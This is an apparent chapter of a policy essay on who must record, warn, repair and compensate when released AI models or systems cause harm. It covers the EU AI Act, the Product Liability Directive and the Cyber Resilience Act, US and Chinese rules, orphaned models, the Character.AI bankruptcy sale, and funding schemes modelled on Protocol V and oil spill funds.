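Some of these tasks are already legal duties, and the European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act sets out what companies must do when an AI system they sold proves dangerous, and a separate directive on defective products determines who pays the people it injures. Both suit the hospital's X-ray software better than B's upload, because they work best when a company sells the product and can still be found.

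### Watching a system after its sale

The AI Act's strictest duties after release apply to high-risk AI systems, which include software for hiring or policing and the AI in many medical devices. A system is a finished product, such as X-ray software with its screens and instructions, while a model is the trained part inside it. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name.

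*Article 72* of the EU AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how its systems perform "throughout their lifetime". This duty does not expire after a set number of years, so as written it lasts long enough to cover harms that appear late. According to *Recital 155*, part of the Act's preamble, the purpose is to let providers improve their systems and correct faults promptly.

Under Article 26, the hospital, as deployer, must also monitor the system, tell the provider about serious incidents, and stop using the system if there is reason to think it is dangerous. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If doctors discover the missed fractures after three years, the logs showing which version read which scan may no longer exist.

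Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Under Article 73, the provider must normally report a serious incident to the national authorities within 15 days of learning of it. The deadline is 10 days if somebody died and 2 days if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and correct the fault, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. But these deadlines start only when somebody recognises an incident, and nine hospitals with two or three missed fractures each may not recognise one.

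The X-ray software also falls under an exception. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because medical-device law has its own reporting system. Missed fractures would be reported there. For other high-risk systems, a deployer takes on the provider's reporting duties if it cannot reach the provider or gets no answer within 24 hours, according to the law firm Freshfields' description of the Commission's draft guidance in *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

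### Who can order a correction

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, without waiting for an order. The provider must also inform its distributors and deployers.

If the provider does nothing, a national authority can intervene. *Article 79*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the authority evaluate a system that seems risky and order an operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. Operators include importers, distributors and deployers as well as providers, so the order could go to the hospital. If the operator fails to act, the authority can restrict the system on its national market. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by Springlex, extends the procedure to systems that the Act bans and to risky systems that break its labelling rules.

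A latent defect may break no rule, because the provider could have run every required test and still missed it. *Article 82* covers this case by letting an authority demand measures for a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people.

When one company both trained the model and sells the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office usually has these powers instead of the national authorities. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets the AI Office impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for every day that such a company ignores an order to correct its system. That could matter for the companion chatbot whose users became isolated, since its company can still change the model.

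The same amendments delayed the high-risk rules because, according to the law firm Cooley, the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. If the hospital discovers the fault next week, it will have to rely mainly on medical-device law.

### What recall can mean for published weights

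The AI Act defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall applies to systems that deployers already have, and means any measure that aims to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. Both definitions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

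These definitions require less than the everyday meaning of the words suggests. A measure only has to aim at the result, so a provider could carry out a recall that leaves thousands of working copies behind. The definition of recall also mentions only deployers, and the Act does not count people who use AI privately as deployers. A recall therefore does not have to reach a copy on an abuser's home computer.

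For general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, Article 93 allows the Commission to "request" that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this as the most extreme available measure. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses the request. But the Act defines recall only for systems, so it is unclear what recalling a model involves.

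Suppose the Commission had asked Z.ai to recall GLM-5.3 a month after the company published the model's weights. Z.ai could have done little more than delete its own page, ask other platforms to delete theirs, tell the companies that rent out the model to stop, and publish the hashes of the affected files with a warning. An order that listed these steps would be easier to obey and enforce than one that only required a "recall".

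The host's position under the AI Act is unclear. A distributor is someone in the supply chain who makes an AI *system* available, and C mostly stores models. The EU's Digital Services Act, its general law on online platforms, is more useful here. Once C knows that a file is illegal, it must act quickly or risk losing its protection from liability. It must also give the uploader reasons for its decision and, unless it is a small company, handle a complaint about it. These rules resemble the compromise on hosts' powers suggested earlier, except that a dangerous model may be legal.

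### Exemptions for open source

The AI Act exempts free and open-source AI systems, but not those that are high-risk or that fall under its bans or transparency rules. A free licence therefore wouldn't exempt the provider of the X-ray software from the Act.

The exemption for general-purpose models removes more of what someone would need to trace a fault. Article 53(2) (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) frees developers of open-source models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and from giving documentation to companies that build on the model. These documents are the Act's closest equivalent to the records that Protocol V requires an army to keep. The European Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models are already transparent. That is reasonable for a model's structure, which anyone can inspect, but people can't get a list of known faults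 by inspecting the weights.

To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the weights and let others use, change and distribute the model for free. Many open-weight licences contain restrictions that could disqualify the developer. Developers also lose the exemption if their model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They must then assess and reduce that risk. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires them to track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrections, to the AI Office. Developers of open-weight models mostly rely on other people's reports to track these incidents.

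Those who modify a general-purpose model have lighter duties than its original developer. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, they take on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Even then, they need to document only the change.

The guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose once its training reaches 10²³ operations, which is typical for a model with a billion weights, about the size of Stable Diffusion 1.5. A third of that would take one modern AI processor a year or more, whereas B stripped out the safeguards in a few hours. The test measures how much computing a modifier used, not how dangerous the result is. This spares hobbyists pointless paperwork, but it also means the Act will almost never treat somebody like B as the developer of a model.

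Under a different rule for high-risk systems, whoever substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system into one, becomes its new provider. Since July, the law has spelled out that the original provider must then share technical documentation, give access for testing, and disclose "known limitations and failure modes". This is very close to what Protocol V requires of an army that has left an area, since the original provider no longer controls the product but must inform and help whoever does. The original provider can avoid the whole duty, though, by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, and a careful lawyer will put that into every licence.

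### The ban on systems that make intimate images

From 2 December 2026, the July amendments to the Act also ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Cooley notes that systems already on the market are not exempt.

The ban covers a system whose provider intends it for this purpose. It also covers one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images "without requiring significant technical modification", if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must prevent the images and correct any misuse the provider observes or hears about. A company whose filters looked adequate at launch could therefore break the law later by ignoring complaints.

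D faces a serious risk of liability under this rule because its app has no safeguards. D may not have known what B had done, but the test is what the app foreseeably does, and D could have learned that by trying the app for an afternoon.

Whether the ban covers A is much less clear. It applies to systems, and the Commission already considers a model published on its own to be outside the labelling rules for systems. The same reasoning would probably exclude A's weights. Even if it didn't, A could argue that further training is a "significant technical modification". A regulator could reply that training this cheap and routine is not significant. Under the preamble to the European Union regulation, corrections need only be reasonable for the system in question, taking account of how the provider released it, "such as open-source releases". A might have to publish a safer version and warn the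 platforms, but not pursue every copy.

B, like A, shared only weights and may well escape the ban for that reason. B made D's app dangerous, but would then be the hardest person to reach under a law meant to stop such apps. The user who made E's picture is also outside the ban if they acted privately, although criminal law may apply. The ban gives E no compensation, which the amendments leave to national law.

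### Liability for defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) will be the main European law on compensation, covering products marketed after 8 December 2026. It requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by their defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Products include software, and the preamble names AI systems among them. It is less certain whether a model's weights alone count as a product, because the preamble excludes mere information and source code.

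A child whose fracture the software missed could claim compensation. Only individuals can claim, so the hospital would have to use its contract or some other law to recover the cost of rechecking its scans. E would have to show that D's app was defective and that the picture had caused her a medically recognised psychological injury, not humiliation alone. If she succeeded, D could not reduce what it owed her because the abuser was also responsible.

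The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects B, and probably a university. It may not protect a company such as Alibaba, because the directive treats a free product as commercial if it is supplied in the course of business, and free models attract customers to paid services. If D builds an excluded model into a paid app, D is liable for the whole app, including the model. No manufacturer can use a licence to limit what it owes an injured person.

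### Is publishing an update enough for control?

Much of the directive depends on how long a product stays within the "manufacturer's control". Under Article 4(5), that period includes the time when the manufacturer "has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades". Phone makers have this ability, as do companies that run models as a service. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot install it on other people's machines.

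Read literally, the definition means that such a developer still has control, because it requires the ability to supply the update, not to install it. The preamble supports this reading and adds the sensible limit that a manufacturer is not liable when the owner fails to install a safety update the manufacturer supplied. The developer would then be responsible for failing to publish a correction, and the hospital for ignoring one it received.

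A developer could reasonably argue the opposite. Unlike a phone, a file of weights on a disk does not check for updates, so the developer could say that a corrected model is a new product. Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one has come out. No court has decided the question. The first reading seems better, because otherwise a developer could avoid responsibility for faults by publishing weights instead of running a service.

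A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Under Article 11(2), it loses that defence if the defect was due to a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety" and the matter was within its control. The directive doesn't oblige manufacturers to publish updates, but they can be liable for harm caused by not doing so.

For the missed fractures, whose cause was in the weights from the start, another defence matters more. A manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when it marketed the product or while it kept control of it. Member states may remove this defence. The X-ray company could hardly rely on it, since a test on small children would have revealed the fault before the first sale. With a more obscure defect, a long period of control would work against the company,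 because the defence would fail once scientific knowledge had advanced enough to reveal the defect.

### When the modifier becomes the manufacturer

Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then markets it counts as a manufacturer. The rule seems to fit B's case, but it applies only to people who market the product commercially. A company that did what B did and charged for it would be covered, though with some odd results.

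Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a change is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee it in its initial risk assessment. Any competent developer of an image model foresees that people will remove the safeguards. If the developer records this in its risk assessment, the modifier can argue that the change was not substantial, so a more thorough assessment weakens the case against the modifier.

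An open licence creates a similar problem. The definition of control includes changes that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to", and a licence that lets anybody modify the model authorises every change in advance. On that reading, A would be liable for what the modifier did, and the modifier would not be. Legislators are unlikely to have meant this, and a court would probably look for more specific consent, but the text permits the argument.

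A modifier can also avoid liability by proving that the defect concerns a part of the product the modification did not affect. This works well for a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag. But fine-tuning can slightly change most of a model's weights, so it may leave no part unaffected. Someone who adapted the X-ray model to read hands could test both versions on the same scans of small children. If both missed the same fractures, that would at least suggest the fault was already in the original.

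### How long a victim has to sue

If a company markets the X-ray model in the EU on 1 March 2027 and another company markets a substantially modified version on 1 June 2030, the directive sets a separate ten-year limit on claims over each version. It extends the limit to 25 years if a personal injury stayed hidden for so long that the victim could not sue in time.

| Version | On the market | Ordinary limit (10 years) | Limit for latent personal injury (25 years) |
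|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2037 | 1 March 2052 |
| Modified | 1 June 2030 | 1 June 2040 | 1 June 2055 |

Within these limits, a victim has three years to sue from when she learned, or reasonably should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The dates in the table assume that a later download does not restart the limits, but the directive leaves this unclear.

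Suppose the original version misreads a three-year-old's scan in May 2036. The arm seems to heal, and doctors don't discover until 2041 that it has grown badly and trace this to the software. The ordinary limit passed in March 2037, but the family can use the longer one because the injury was latent. Under the three-year rule, they have until 2044.

A second child has the same accident, but the hospital uses the modified version, and her doctors discover everything in July 2039. Three years from then would give her family until July 2042 to sue. But the ordinary limit ends on 1 June 2040, and the extension probably does not help them, because they had almost eleven months to sue before that date. She would therefore have less time than the first child, even though her injury was discovered earlier.

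Her family could also find that both companies have a defence. The modifier might prove that the fault came from a part of the model it had not affected. The original developer could then argue that its own ten years ran out in March 2037. The family could reply that the directive sets a later starting date for a modified product and does not limit that date to claims against the modifier. That reading is fairer, but the family would have to pay lawyers to test it.

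These rules are generous compared with the five-year limit in the Future of Life Institute's bill, and many would work for a model that stays in use for a decade. They are less suited to a fault that keeps injuring new people. For example, a child first harmed by the original version in 2038, with an injury that is obvious at once, gets nothing under the directive.

### Does the Cyber Resilience Act reach weights?

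The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of digital products, comes closest to a general duty to maintain software. A manufacturer must deal with security flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and must keep each security update available for at least ten years. If attackers are exploiting a flaw, the manufacturer must alert the authorities within 24 hours, send fuller information within 72 hours, and inform affected users. The reporting duties have applied since September 2026, and the rest will apply from December 2027.

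The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and components marketed separately, but it defines software as computer code. Model weights are data that code loads, so on their own they probably fall outside it. A finished product that contains a model can fall within it. Under the European Union amendments, a high-risk AI system within the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act can satisfy the AI Act's security requirements by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act, so legislators clearly expected it to cover some AI systems.

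A company that stopped updating the talking doll after two years would normally break the five-year rule. But the rule covers security flaws, such as one that lets a stranger speak through the doll. If nobody has tampered with the doll and it tells a child to do something dangerous, that is probably not a security flaw. The X-ray software is outside the regulation because medical devices have their own rules. Non-commercial open-source software is mostly outside too, though organisations that support important projects have light duties.

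If a court decided that weights were software, the regulation would require a commercial developer to support each release for years and report attacks on it. The developer still wouldn't have to do anything about someone who deliberately hurt a third person by using the model as its designers intended.

### The United States

American law leaves most duties after release to the courts. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, a summary that many state courts consult, supports a duty to warn after a sale if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. The duty applies only if the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify and effectively reach the people who need the warning, and can reasonably assume they are unaware of the danger. The risk must also be serious enough to justify the effort of warning them.

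A would often fail the identification part of this test, since it doesn't know who has its model. But A can reach C, and C can reach anybody with an account, so a court might expect A to try. The X-ray company has a list of customers, so it couldn't make the same argument. The test also applies only if courts accept that an AI model is a product. That is unsettled, though in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over Character.AI's chatbot app go ahead.

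The restatement's duty to recall is much narrower. A seller is liable over a recall only if it fails to carry out one that a government order specifically required, or if it begins one voluntarily and does it carelessly. The second condition gives companies worried about liability a reason not to begin a voluntary recall.

Two state laws add reporting duties for the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report. California's definition covers events such as a catastrophe or injuries after a developer loses control of a model. Neither E's picture nor the missed fractures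 would qualify. Both laws let the state fine a developer that fails to report, but once a developer has reported, neither law requires it to warn users, correct the model or take it down.

Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. According to Reuters, they agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow in January. Good auditors might ask what a company does about its old models, but these commitments give no rights to people harmed by those models.

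### China

China's binding rules focus on services. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a company that offers such a service to the Chinese public and discovers illegal output must stop the output, correct the model (for instance by further training), and report to the authorities. This duty to repair is stricter than any in the American laws and has no size threshold, but it applies to whoever runs the service. If D ran its app in China, D would have to act, but A might not, because it could have published the weights without offering a service to anyone there.

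China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026, is guidance with no penalties of its own. The previous version, from 2025, already recognised that a defect in an open foundation model can spread to models built on it. That warning is more relevant to Alibaba's Qwen and its many derivatives than any of the American laws, but it does not make Alibaba responsible for tracing inherited defects.

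### Who must do what under each rule

| Rule | Record | Warn | Repair | Compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider monitors performance; deployer keeps logs | Provider informs deployers and authorities | Provider; authorities can also order deployers and others to act | Nobody |
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developer tracks serious incidents | Developer informs the AI Office | Developer reduces the risk; the Commission can request a recall | Nobody |
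| AI Act, other open-source general-purpose models | Developer summarises the training data | Nobody | Developer, if the Commission requests it | Nobody |
| AI Act, ban on intimate images | Nobody | Nobody | Provider of the system corrects reported misuse | Nobody |
| Product Liability Directive | No duty, but a court can presume a defect if a company withholds evidence | No duty | No duty, but a missing safety update can make the manufacturer liable | Manufacturer or commercial modifier; sometimes an importer or distributor |
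| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer documents security flaws | Manufacturer informs authorities and users | Manufacturer, during the support period | Nobody |
| US tort law | Nobody | Seller, if a reasonable seller would | Seller, if the government orders a recall or the seller starts one | Seller that fails in these duties |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models document their safety practices | The same developers inform the state | Nobody | Nobody |
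| White House accord | Signatories, through voluntary audits | No deadline announced | No deadline announced | No deadline announced |
| China's 2023 measures | Service provider keeps records of illegal use | Service provider informs the authorities | Service provider stops the output and corrects the model | Left to other laws |
| China's Framework 3.0 | Guidance only | Guidance only | Guidance only | Nobody |

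## Models whose developers are gone or which predate the rules

Nearly every duty in these laws depends on a company that still exists, and many apply only to products that reached the market after a certain date. An image model from 2022 may meet neither condition. Protocol V has a similar gap, because many of the world's explosive remnants of war are older than the treaty.

### Bombs older than the treaty

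Article 2 of the United Nations text defines a remnant as "existing" if it was there before the protocol entered into force for the state where it lies, so the cut-off date differs from member to member. The articles on clearing, recording, warning and general assistance don't apply to existing remnants. Article 7 instead gives each member the right to seek and receive help, "where appropriate", from other states and international organisations. A member "in a position to do so" must provide help "as necessary and feasible".

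This removes other duties besides clearance. The army that fired the shells has no greater responsibility than any other member, and it need not hand over its old records. The duty to help with victims' care and rehabilitation doesn't apply either, because it is in Article 8, which covers only newer remnants.

States had an obvious reason to want a cut-off. GICHD mentions that disposal teams in Belarus sometimes find munitions from the Napoleonic Wars, and few governments would join a treaty that might make them pay to clear those.

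Laos shows the effect of the cut-off. Between 1964 and 1973, American aircraft dropped more than two million tons of bombs there, including about 270 million submunitions, of which perhaps 80 million failed to explode. Protocol V entered into force 33 years after the bombing ended, so the unexploded submunitions all count as existing remnants. Under the treaty, the United States owes Laos no more than any other member able to help.

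The United States has paid for a lot of clearance, but it began in the 1990s, before the protocol was negotiated, so Article 7 can't be the original reason. In 2016, President Obama promised $90 million over three years. Help that depends on goodwill can stop suddenly. Clearance teams in Laos had to stop work when the United States froze foreign aid in January 2025.

### Cut-off dates in AI law

The European Union's new directive on defective products applies only to products marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026. Under Article 21, a 1985 directive still governs earlier products. That directive doesn't mention software, so lawyers dispute whether it covers a downloaded program. It also doesn't extend the deadline for injuries that take years to appear. If an X-ray program went on sale in March 2024, claims under the old rules end in March 2034, so a child whose injury is discovered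 in 2035 is too late to claim under them.

The AI Act treats earlier products in several different ways.

| Rule | What happens to earlier systems and models |
|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | The 1985 directive still applies |
| AI Act, ban on intimate images | No exemption |
| AI Act, marking of AI output | Same duty, from a date four months later than for new systems |
| AI Act, general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | Developer has until 2 August 2027 to comply |
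| AI Act, high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start | Exempt until the design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 |

The exemption for old high-risk systems could discourage repairs, because a provider has to comply with the whole set of rules only if it redesigns the system. A small correction probably wouldn't count as a significant change, but the provider has to make that judgment and may leave the system alone rather than risk being wrong.

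If models are dated from their first release, every model that Hugging Face listed in October 2026 predates the new directive, and people will keep using many of them for years.

The gap is smaller than this suggests, because the directive applies to the product that injured somebody. If D launches its photo app in 2027, the app is a new product even though the model inside it dates from 2022.

The rule is less clear when a company keeps offering an old model for download. The directive defines placing on the market as the first supply of "a product", but doesn't specify whether the product is the model or each copy. European law on physical goods normally applies to each item separately. If courts did the same for software, the cut-off would exempt only copies obtained before 9 December 2026, and companies would have a good reason to review the old models they still offer.

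On either reading, the new directive doesn't cover a hospital's copy from 2024 or an app that D launched in 2025.

### When there is no developer to ask

A model is orphaned if people still use it but its developer no longer exists, can't be found or is beyond the reach of the law.

When a company that runs its model as a service becomes insolvent, it eventually stops paying for the computers and the model goes offline. This ends the hazard, though it may also destroy logs that victims need. When the developer of an open-weight model closes, however, the copies keep working and nobody responds to fault reports.

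When a maker can't be found, the directive allows an injured person to ask a distributor to name a responsible company in the EU or the distributor's own supplier. A distributor that can't do so within a month becomes liable itself. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces. E might use it against a shop that sold D's app. It probably wouldn't work against C, because the rule for platforms covers those where consumers buy from traders, and B gave the model away.

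If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive also lets the victim claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, she can claim from a fulfilment service provider, a company that does at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching. Downloaded software needs none of these services, so a foreign developer that sells it directly to Europeans may have nobody in the EU who is liable for it. A European judgment against the developer can be hard to enforce abroad.

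Protocol V rarely leaves explosive remnants without a responsible party, because somebody nearly always controls the land. Model weights have no equivalent controller, so someone would have to take on responsibility for them. A platform or public body could hold the vanished developer's records, read its mail and post warnings on its old page. It could do most of the recording and warning, but might struggle to correct a fault without the training data or the people who built the model.

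### What the buyer of Character.AI gets

Character Technologies, the company behind the companion chatbot app Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Families had sued the company over teenagers who harmed themselves or died by suicide after using the app, and it had settled several of these cases. The company's chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

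Character.ai announced the result of its auction on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A firm named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of over $32 million. Disney won a permanent licence to some of the technology, and certain legal claims, for $20 million. A court in Delaware is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

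The buyer would get nearly everything it needs to run the service. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the schedule for its opening bid listed all models and weights, users' account details and chats, and nine patents. The same article reports that the buyer was one day old when the seller selected it. A judge later made the seller name the buyer's backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

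Before the sale, 66 of the 86 staff moved to Disney, according to *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026). The buyer will have the models' weights, but perhaps few of the people who know why the models behave as they do.

Responsibility for past harm may not pass to the buyer either. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract the firm signed in November, when it was offering $10 million. The contract requires a court order finding that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closes. The seller's promises about privacy consents and age checks lapse at closing, and the contract sets no safety rules after that. The company's December announcement says the buyer is committed to high safety standards, but users can't easily enforce that commitment.

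The sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. State attorneys general who object to the sale say minors hold 2.1 million of the more than 21 million American accounts. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, points out that deleting the chats doesn't remove what the models learned from them. The states therefore asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data too. They cited earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, made companies destroy models built on improperly obtained data. That remedy suits a closed model because one company holds all the copies.

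Leaving the children's chats out of the sale protects the children's privacy, but it could also prevent the buyer from studying how a model responded to a suicidal teenager. If the chats stay with a company that is winding itself up, somebody may eventually delete this evidence. A neutral custodian could keep the chats sealed for investigators and the families.

Bankruptcy has deadlines for claims, so it is poorly suited to harm that appears late. Character.ai argued that its 163 million users were not creditors and proposed to inform them through blog posts and links in the app, according to *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026). Someone who connects her illness to the chatbot in 2030 may find that the deadline passed years earlier and no money is left.

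A bankruptcy court can let a buyer take on some of a failed company's responsibilities but not others. In 2009, a new General Motors bought the old company's business free of most earlier claims but agreed to take over its legal duty to recall its cars. When a deadly ignition switch fault became public in 2014, the new company recalled 2.6 million cars, most of which the old one had built. In 2016, a US federal appeals court held that the sale could not block claims by owners whom the old company had never properly told about the fault.

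A court that approves the sale of an AI company could likewise require the buyer to keep records, read reports of harm and correct serious faults, even if the buyer doesn't pay for past harm. Buyers may resist these conditions. The November contract rules out any obligation the buyer hasn't agreed to, and *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that lawsuits and regulatory trouble had already put off bidders before the bankruptcy. If no buyer accepts the conditions, a closed model can be switched off, but an open-weight model would still have no one responsible for it.

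### How the oil industry pays for spills

Tanker accidents raise many of the same problems, since the owner may be a shell company with one ship, and sometimes nobody knows whose oil has washed up. Under treaties from 1992, the shipowner pays first, even if it was not at fault, up to a limit based on the ship's size. Tankers carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have insurance. If the owner can't pay, or the damage exceeds the limit, an international fund pays the rest, up to a total of roughly $280 million per spill.

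Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea in a member state pay into the fund in proportion to how much they receive. A claimant must show that the oil came from a ship, but does not have to identify the ship. In 2021, the fund agreed to treat tar that had covered Israeli beaches as a spill from an unknown ship.

Since 1978, this fund and its predecessor have dealt with more than 150 incidents and settled most claims out of court. They have been less able to cover the largest spills. The tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, and Spanish courts eventually put the damage at about €1.6 billion. The insurer and the fund together had about €172 million available for compensation. Some states later joined a supplementary fund with a much higher limit.

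A similar rule for AI would greatly help E. She would have to show that an AI system had made the picture, but she wouldn't have to trace it back through D, C, B and A to find out which model it was or whose. However, the fund would face many more claims than one for large oil spills, because fake nudes are far more common. They are also harder to identify than spills, since they are sometimes hard to tell from real pictures. The fund might have to offer modest fixed payments and limit them to serious cases.

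A fund for old models would also need different time limits. Oil claimants must sue within three years of the damage and six years of the incident, which would exclude most latent harm. The oil fund also does not pay for spills from before a state joined, so the new fund would need a different rule there too.

### Four sources of money

| Source | Who pays | Old and orphaned models | Main weakness |
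|---|---|---|---|
| Trust funds, as in Protocol V | States that choose to | Yes, if donors agree | Donors can stop at any time |
| National schemes under the Product Liability Directive | Each state decides, preferably without using taxes | Possible, but a state would have to include older products | No state has to create one |
| Compulsory insurance | Each developer or deployer, through premiums | No, unless a policy is already in place | Cover can end when the company does |
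| Industry levy | Companies now in business | Yes | Careful companies pay for careless ones |

Under Article 8 of the protocol, members "in a position to do so" must contribute to trust funds, but no member has a fixed share. GICHD explains that United Nations agencies run these funds and that the same kinds of help are available for existing remnants. An AI trust fund like this would be easy to set up, but its funding would depend on how much members chose to give each year.

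Article 8(5) of the directive is better suited to orphaned models. It allows states to compensate people injured by defective products when the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, or when nobody is liable under the directive. A state could use it to compensate the child whose fracture was missed, but E would still have to show that D's app was defective.

Insurance works well while a company is in business, but many liability policies cover only claims that arrive while the policy is in force. A developer that closes in 2028 may therefore leave nothing for a child whose doctors discover the injury in 2033. The law could require the developer to buy cover for later claims before it closes, but an insolvent company can't afford it. It would be safer to require a deposit at release, much as American mining companies must put up money in advance to restore the land. A small non-profit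 might struggle to pay the deposit, so the requirement would make sense only for models with serious known hazards.

A levy can raise a lot of money at a low rate. For example, a hypothetical levy of 0.1% on yearly sales of $100 billion would raise $100 million. That would cover 5,000 payments of $15,000 each and leave $25 million for tracing orphaned models and warning their users.

### Should today's companies pay for yesterday's models?

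A levy would make a company founded in 2027 pay for a model that somebody else published in 2022 and then abandoned, even if the new company filters its training data carefully and maintains everything it releases. The company has no control over the older model, and its ability to pay doesn't distinguish it from many companies that have nothing to do with AI.

Supporters of a levy could reply that new AI companies profit from research, tools and customers that earlier releases helped to create. This is partly true, but hospitals and farmers benefited from those releases too. The argument is also weaker for some companies, since a developer of weather models may have gained very little from an old image model.

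American law has charged both polluters and industry more broadly for cleaning up contaminated land. The Superfund law of 1980 makes polluters pay to clean up old sites, even if their dumping was legal at the time. For sites whose polluters had disappeared or couldn't pay, it set up a fund, financed largely by taxes on oil and chemicals. Companies that had never polluted a site also paid these taxes, and many resented it. Congress let the taxes expire at the end of 1995. By the early 2000s, the fund had spent nearly all the tax revenue, and ordinary taxpayers took over most of its costs. Congress brought the taxes back in 2021 and 2022. The priority list still has about 1,300 sites, several times as many as the government has cleaned up and removed from it.

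There is a reasonable case for using general taxes to address harm from models released before any rules existed, because governments let developers publish them and the public got useful tools for free. But each government would pay for harm to its own residents, so a country with no AI industry would bear the cost of models trained in the United States or China, just as Laos bears much of the cost of American bombs.

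If neither companies nor taxpayers pay, the victims do. They had no say in the release and usually no way to insure against the harm. In the example above, the levy costs a company one-thousandth of its sales, but without it a victim loses $15,000 that she may not have. This difference seems a better argument for a levy than any claim that present companies deserve to pay.

Legislators could make the levy less unfair by basing it on revenue from AI, so that hobbyists and universities pay nothing. Companies that keep records and maintain their old models could pay a lower rate. The fund should also recover its money from the original developer whenever it can find one, so that developers can't simply close down and leave their competitors to pay. Deposits at release could gradually replace the levy for new models, but models already in circulation would still need it because nobody collected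 deposits for them.
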